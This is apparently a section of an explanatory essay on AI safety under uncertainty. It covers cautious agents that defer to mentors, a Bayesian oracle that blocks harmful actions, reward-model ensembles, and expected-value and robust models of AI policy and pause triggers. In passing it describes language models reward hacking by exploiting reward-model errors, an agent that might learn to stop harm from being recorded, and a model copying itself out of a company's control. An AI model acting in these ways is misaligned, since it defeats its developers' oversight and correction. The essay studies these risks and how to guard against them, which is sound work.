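A cautious agent avoids unfamiliar actions and so may never learn that they are safe. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let the agent hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person. The agent updates the probabilities of its models by Bayes' rule and ranks the models from most to least probable. It then takes models from the top until their total probability exceeds a chosen level, β, and plans for the worst of them.

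For example, an agent might have three models with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A new action is worth 0.9 under the first two and 0.1 under the third, while a familiar action is worth 0.5 under all three. With β at 0.85, the agent considers only the first two models and tries the new action. With β at 0.95, it also considers the third model and keeps to the familiar action.

To decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to its credences. It uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do, and hands over the decision if that estimate exceeds the value its own plan guarantees by more than a random margin. When plausible models disagree about what the agent's plan would achieve, the guaranteed value tends to be low, so the agent asks the mentor more often.

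Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it asks the mentor to act falls towards zero. They also prove that with a high enough β, the agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given kind. The designers do not need to list the events they fear. The mentor acts in the agent's place instead of watching for danger, because a person who would never cause a complicated disaster by accident might still fail to recognise a plan that leads to one.

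The guarantee covers harmless novelties as well as harmful ones, but not disasters that have already happened once. It also requires the agent's models to include the true one. Cohen and Hutter meet this requirement by including every computable model, but no computer could carry out the resulting calculation. They also cite experiments by Chris Gaskett in which planning for the very worst case did more harm than good, which is a reason to keep β below 1.

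A lower β creates a different danger, because the agent may leave an unlikely catastrophe out of its calculation. Claude Mythos 5 at one point put the chance that its target was real at 1–2%. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 would have ignored that chance, while an agent that maximised expected value would still have counted it.

### A cautious limit on the chance of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) keeps such possibilities by weighing how probable a theory is against how much harm it predicts. It proposes a separate program that blocks an agent's action if the probability of harm might be too high. The program does not choose actions, so the agent can still pursue its goals by any method its designers like.

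For each theory, the program multiplies the theory's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts. It selects the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's prediction as its estimate of the risk:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

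The ordinary Bayesian average of the risk is 4.5%, so a program with a limit of 5% would allow the action. The cautious program selects theory B, estimates the risk at 30% and blocks the action. Planning for the worst theory, C, would have given an estimate of 90%, even though C is probably wrong.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if the observations are independent samples from a fixed process, the cautious estimate will eventually be at least as high as the true probability of harm. But if theory C is true in the example, the estimate of 30% is far too low, and it becomes reliable only after enough data have raised C's probability. The proof does not establish how much data this takes.

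The proof also needs the true theory to start with a probability above zero. Otherwise the data will favour the theories closest to the truth, as happened with the betting agent, and those theories may predict much less harm than the true one. The designers need data that show when harm has occurred. Bengio and colleagues leave producing such data to future work, and point out that an agent might learn to prevent the system from recording harm.

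### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can apply the same idea to language models without listing situations or theories. They often train a language model to produce answers that get high scores from a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then tends to give answers that the reward model overrates, an example of reward hacking. One remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest score, or to subtract a penalty when the scores disagree.

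Suppose three reward models give an honest answer scores of 7, 7 and 6, and a misleading one scores of 10, 10 and 3. The misleading answer wins if answers are ranked by their average score, but the honest one wins if they are ranked by their lowest score. Thomas Coste and colleagues tested both rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Both rules reduced overoptimization, in which a language model's answers score higher without getting better, and almost eliminated it when they were used only to pick the best of many answers.

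Taking the minimum fails when all the reward models make the same mistake. If all three overrate long answers, a padded answer might score 8, 8 and 7 and beat the honest one with every model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors. Groups of reward models worked better than single ones, especially when the models' training differed in the first stage and not just the last. But some forms of reward hacking remained because all the models in a group made similar errors.

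This evidence is from 2023, and today's systems are much more capable. But the problem of shared errors should remain as long as developers train all their reward models on similar data. A language model that searches harder for high scores may also be more likely to find the errors that all the reward models share.

### When the set leaves out the truth

Every method that plans for the worst member of a set can fail when the truth lies outside the set, and shared errors are one way this happens. If the betting agent considers only success rates from 0.65 to 0.75, it expects to gain at least 0.125 per bet. If the true rate is 0.5, it loses 0.25 per bet on average, as does the Bayesian agent that assumed a rate of 0.7. Planning for the worst case doesn't prevent this loss, because betting has a positive expected value at every rate the agent considers.

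A wider set makes this less likely, but the agent then gives up more by being cautious. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses offer a better compromise because they can be precise about what the agent understands and leave the rest unspecified, though the agent still has to know which parts of its environment it does not understand.

A robust agent, like a Bayesian one, needs to check whether its results are plausible under its assumptions. If every success rate it considers possible is at least 0.65, the probability of 50 or fewer successes in 100 trials is below one in 500. An agent that sees such a result should widen the set of rates it considers or ask for help, and decline the bet in the meantime.

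## Choosing public and company policy on advanced AI

An AI agent can widen its set of models and try again moments after its results look wrong, but a government deciding how fast to develop advanced AI may wait years for a result and cannot try again if that result is human extinction. Economists have applied expected value to this decision using small models, in which every assumption is a number that readers can change. Supporters of robustness have proposed strategies that depend less on such numbers but have not yet tested these strategies in simulations.

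### How much risk faster growth could justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI system that speeds up economic growth but could kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and brings a probability δ of extinction. Someone who maximises expected utility should stop when:

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g ÷ δ

The left side is about 6 in the United States, where economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and a year's consumption is around $40,000. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money.

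Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year. If δ is 1%, the right side is 10, so society should use the AI until people value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If δ is 2%, the right side is 5, which is already below 6, so society should not use the AI at all. The answer changes at a δ of about 1.7%. Jones calls both the 1% and 2% values "completely made up".

How long society should use the AI also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2 or more, utility has an upper limit that no amount of consumption can exceed. With δ at 1%, the results are:

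| γ | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, a safer AI can increase total risk. If δ fell to 0.5%, society should use the AI for 140 years, with a 50% chance of extinction over that period.

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table shows the highest probability of extinction at which taking the gamble still maximises expected utility:

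| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because it would only raise a person's yearly utility from 6 to 7. Longer lives add whole years of utility, so if AI brings 10% growth, also halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk about sixfold. A strategist with the same γ who puts the risk at 10% should therefore accept it if AI would halve the death rate, but not if AI would only make people richer.

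Caring more about the future can also raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption, with γ at 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but rises from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves it.

Jones acknowledges that the models leave out safety research and the possibility of waiting until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause. A year later, Houlden reported that a coding error had made the program miss some of the best solutions. With the error corrected, pausing was the best choice under some assumptions.

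### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop advanced AI. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's economic output per person, about $85,000, and the estimate counts only people already alive.

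The best amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1%, and spending can affect only half of that risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the part it can affect. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

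This result, from a March 2025 draft, is inconsistent with the value Jones puts on a life. The spending would cost about $134,000 per person over ten years, while lowering everyone's risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 per person. The calculation seems to treat ten years of spending as if it reduced consumption for only one year. With that corrected, the first $1,000 per person would buy only about $400 worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero. 15.8% would be right if the initial risk were 10%, as the strategist estimates.

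Counting future people could reverse the corrected answer again. Jones's modest allowance for them triples the value of avoiding extinction, so the first $1,000 would buy safety worth about $1,200.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mainly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If the main case overstates the best amount, the simulations probably do too. A government also has to choose one amount without knowing which run resembles the real world, and the amount with the highest expected utility may not be the average of the best amounts.

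### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. The calculation counts only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would permanently lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if:

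(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These limits compare launching now with never launching. Society could also wait while researchers reduce the risk. If the risk falls by the same fraction every year, the delay that maximises life expectancy is:

delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

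Here p₀ is the initial risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best delay is zero.

Suppose the initial risk is 10% and research lowers it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year reduces the risk by one percentage point, but about 2.5% of people die in the meantime, so launching immediately is better. If research halves the risk each year, the best delay is about 19 months. Waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than about 20% a year.

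Changing other assumptions can reverse the answer more than once. With an initial risk of 50% and no progress on safety, launching immediately maximises life expectancy. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, never launching is better. If, in addition, life after a successful launch would be twice as good, launching immediately is better again.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, which Haggstrom finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the online discussion of the paper expects people to use it as a vague case for acceleration, even though its calculation leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy and leaves the interests of future generations to later work. Including those interests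 could change the conclusion, because Bostrom's earlier work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

Jones and Bostrom also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones notes that many people consider the risk of extinction worse, and anyone who does should accept less risk than is optimal in these models.

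### Strategies that rely less on forecasts

In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the probability estimates that such models start from. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the probability of an asteroid impact from theory. Nobody has a record of similar past events or an established theory for extinction caused by AI, so the estimates rest on forecasters' judgement. A forecaster's good results on ordinary questions do not show that they can judge such a rare event. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible.

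Someone who maximises expected value can reply that a rough probability may be enough. In Jones's second model, with γ at 2 and a halved death rate, every estimate below 29% leads to the same choice. This is a good reply to someone whose estimates range from 2% to 20%, but not to someone who cannot rule out 50%.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a national strategy in the same spirit. They worry that countries will race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they expect whoever develops it first to gain a lasting advantage. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down. Their recommendations, which draw on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, are to make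 the AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also published by RAND, that resilience can be a competitive advantage. The argument starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which is that some failures are inevitable in complex systems with closely connected parts because nobody can foresee how small faults will combine. If AI causes many such accidents, a country should care about the benefits that remain after subtracting the damage.

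Suppose one country starts using advanced AI immediately, gains 10 points a year and loses 4 to accidents. A second country starts two years later but is more resilient, so it loses only 2. The second country's total catches up after eight years. If maintaining resilience reduces its total by 1 point a year, including during the delay, catching up takes 16 years. But if, with that same reduction, the first country would lose only 1 point a year to accidents and the second would lose 0.5, the second never catches up. Resilience is therefore a hedge against frequent accidents, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely they are.

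Jackson deliberately focuses on futures between abundance and extinction, which is a serious limitation for the strategist. Backup systems and emergency services help a country recover from an accident, but they may do little if alignment is hard and the first serious failure is permanent.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the ideas of Robust Decision Making to AI companies' safety policies. These policies concentrate on preventing disasters and contain little guidance on how companies and governments should work together when prevention fails. For example, Mengesha finds no clear plan for a case in which a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself further.

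The proposed remedy is a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Participants might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

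The registry suits people who disagree about probabilities, because a company that puts the risk of an escaped model at 0.1% and an agency that puts it at 10% can still agree on who should shut down which servers. They would probably disagree about how much to spend preparing for an escape.

### What a simulation could add

No one appears to have completed a Robust Decision Making study of AI policy. Max Reddel's series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* proposes one. Researchers would first build a simulation in which governments, companies and users respond to one another. Mengesha uses the method's ideas but does not run a simulation.

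*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises in which 119 officials and experts responded to the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. Their recommendations consistently depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely. Robust Decision Making also involves finding such judgements, but the exercises were meant to explore one scenario in depth rather than test policies in thousands.

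Jones's table of acceptable risks is a small example of what a study might find. It contains twelve futures, which combine three values of γ with two levels of growth and two death rates. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the gamble is a mistake only in the four futures where γ is 2 or 3 and the death rate is unchanged. Scenario discovery would therefore produce a single box with 100% coverage and 100% density.

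The same four of the twelve futures are the problem for any risk between 7.1% and 26.5%. People who disagree about whether the risk is 10% or 20% could therefore set that dispute aside and ask whether AI would lengthen lives and what extra wealth is worth. More accurate forecasts would not answer the second question, because it is about values. But all twelve futures come from one simple model, and none includes the option of waiting.

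### Plans that change at a trigger

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues developed a planning method that allows for waiting and changing course, and applied it to water management in the Netherlands. Planners first work out the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough. They then map the measures that could replace it, choose a first step and keep the later ones available. They monitor indicators called signposts, and must start the next step when a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger.

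For example, a city might raise its dikes now and reserve land for a storm barrier. If the dikes are adequate until the sea has risen 60 centimetres, the sea rises one centimetre a year, and the barrier takes 20 years to build, construction must start when the sea has risen 40 centimetres.

AI companies' if-then commitments have a similar structure. A company promises to add particular safeguards or withhold a system if its tests show that the system has a certain dangerous capability. Mengesha credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers, but notes that they deal with each type of hazard separately and do little to coordinate with other organisations. A full pathway would also specify what to do if the safeguards did not work or were not ready in time.

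Triggers are harder to set when progress is exponential. Suppose a company needs new safeguards by the time its AI can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, and the safeguards take six months to install. If the length of the tasks doubles every four months, work must start at about 14 hours. If it doubles every two months, work must start at 5 hours. A company that expected the slower rate and waited for the 14-hour mark would have three months left if progress followed the faster rate.

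When AI progress is fast and preparation is slow, a company has reason to act on expected progress, because it might start too late if it waits to observe the acceleration in research. Anthropic has said that it met its threshold for AI-accelerated research based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. But a trigger based on expectations requires a forecast, so adaptive planning does less to reduce the need for forecasting in these conditions.

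Bostrom reaches a similar kind of plan by maximising expected value. In one version of the timing model, researchers test a system repeatedly as they make it safer, and riskier systems fail more often. The best plan is to launch soon after good results and wait longer after bad ones. In all eight scenarios, this plan had a higher expected utility than a fixed launch date, by at most 3.6%. In one scenario, however, it was less cautious, as testing brought the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raised the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%.

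### When a trigger requires a company to stop alone

The value of a trigger depends on whether people act on it. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. The three-policy example shows how maximising expected value could justify such a change. Suppose new tests raise the probability that alignment is hard to 0.8. If the probability that a rival moves first is about 4% under both policies, the long pause has an expected value of 62.7 and staged release has 58.7. But if pausing unilaterally would raise that probability above about 12%, and the other two probabilities shrink in proportion, staged release has the higher expected value.

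A supporter of commitments can reply that every company can make this argument when it reaches its own trigger. If they all do, none will stop, even if all would prefer a joint pause. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company dropped a promise because circumstances had changed or because keeping it had become expensive. Mengesha discusses a rule that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. The rule's conditions are explicit, but Mengesha points out that it relaxes the commitment without improving anyone's ability to limit the damage.

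Some intermediate options require less trust. A company with a lead could pause until its rivals catch up. Bostrom considers this relatively attractive because the pause would end by itself, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. Governments could also agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

### How well the methods transfer from climate policy

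AI policy is harder to simulate than a reservoir because rivals react to it. A pause in one country may encourage another to speed up, whereas a water company's preparations do not make a drought more likely. When rivals react this way, the states in the strategist's table depend on the choice being made. Climate negotiators face a similar problem in predicting how other countries will respond to their policies, but not in predicting how the atmosphere will.

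Game theory can represent such reactions. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race to AGI as a series of games and finds that shared risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. Mengesha is less hopeful about cooperation without new institutions, citing experiments in which players had to pay into a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, they contributed too little, even if they all wanted to avoid it.

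A second difference is that AI policy has no validated simulation. Robalino and Lempert could require their climate-policy model to reproduce fifty years of economic growth and energy use, but no comparable record exists of societies living with AI that surpasses human abilities. Robust Decision Making analysts vary a simulation's assumptions, which helps only if somebody has thought of the important relationships. Expected-value models have the same weakness, and the reversals in Jones's and Bostrom's results show how much such results depend on what the modelers include. These models are small, though, which makes their mistakes easier to find.

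Governments and AI companies may also have much less time to learn than a coastal city, which can watch the sea for decades before it builds a barrier. Mengesha argues that AI incidents may be too severe, and the time to respond too short, for institutions to learn by trial and error as they did with nuclear safety. This counts against plans that rely on later corrections, but it is also a reason to prepare the corrections now, since nobody will have time to negotiate them during a crisis.

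### What robust options cost

Planning for bad outcomes can itself cause harm. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or computing power might accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden once it ends. People could also die who would have lived without the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, so if AI could eventually prevent most of those deaths, postponing it by a year might lead to tens of millions more.

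Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on how likely people are to need it. Suppose a disaster would reduce the value of the outcome by 55 points and a precaution would prevent it. If the precaution itself reduces the value by 2 points, whether or not it turns out to be needed, it has a positive expected value when the probability of the disaster is above 3.6%. If it reduces the value by 20 points, the probability has to be above 36%. A registry of emergency plans may be like the first precaution, while a long pause or spending a tenth of GDP on safety could easily be like the second.

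A supporter of robustness can accept this calculation without naming an exact probability. People who disagree about whether the risk is 5% or 30% can still agree to take the precaution that gives up 2 points. They can also agree to reject the one that gives up 20, unless they are willing to give up extra points to avoid the worst case. If their estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, they would have to decide how much weight to give the higher ones.
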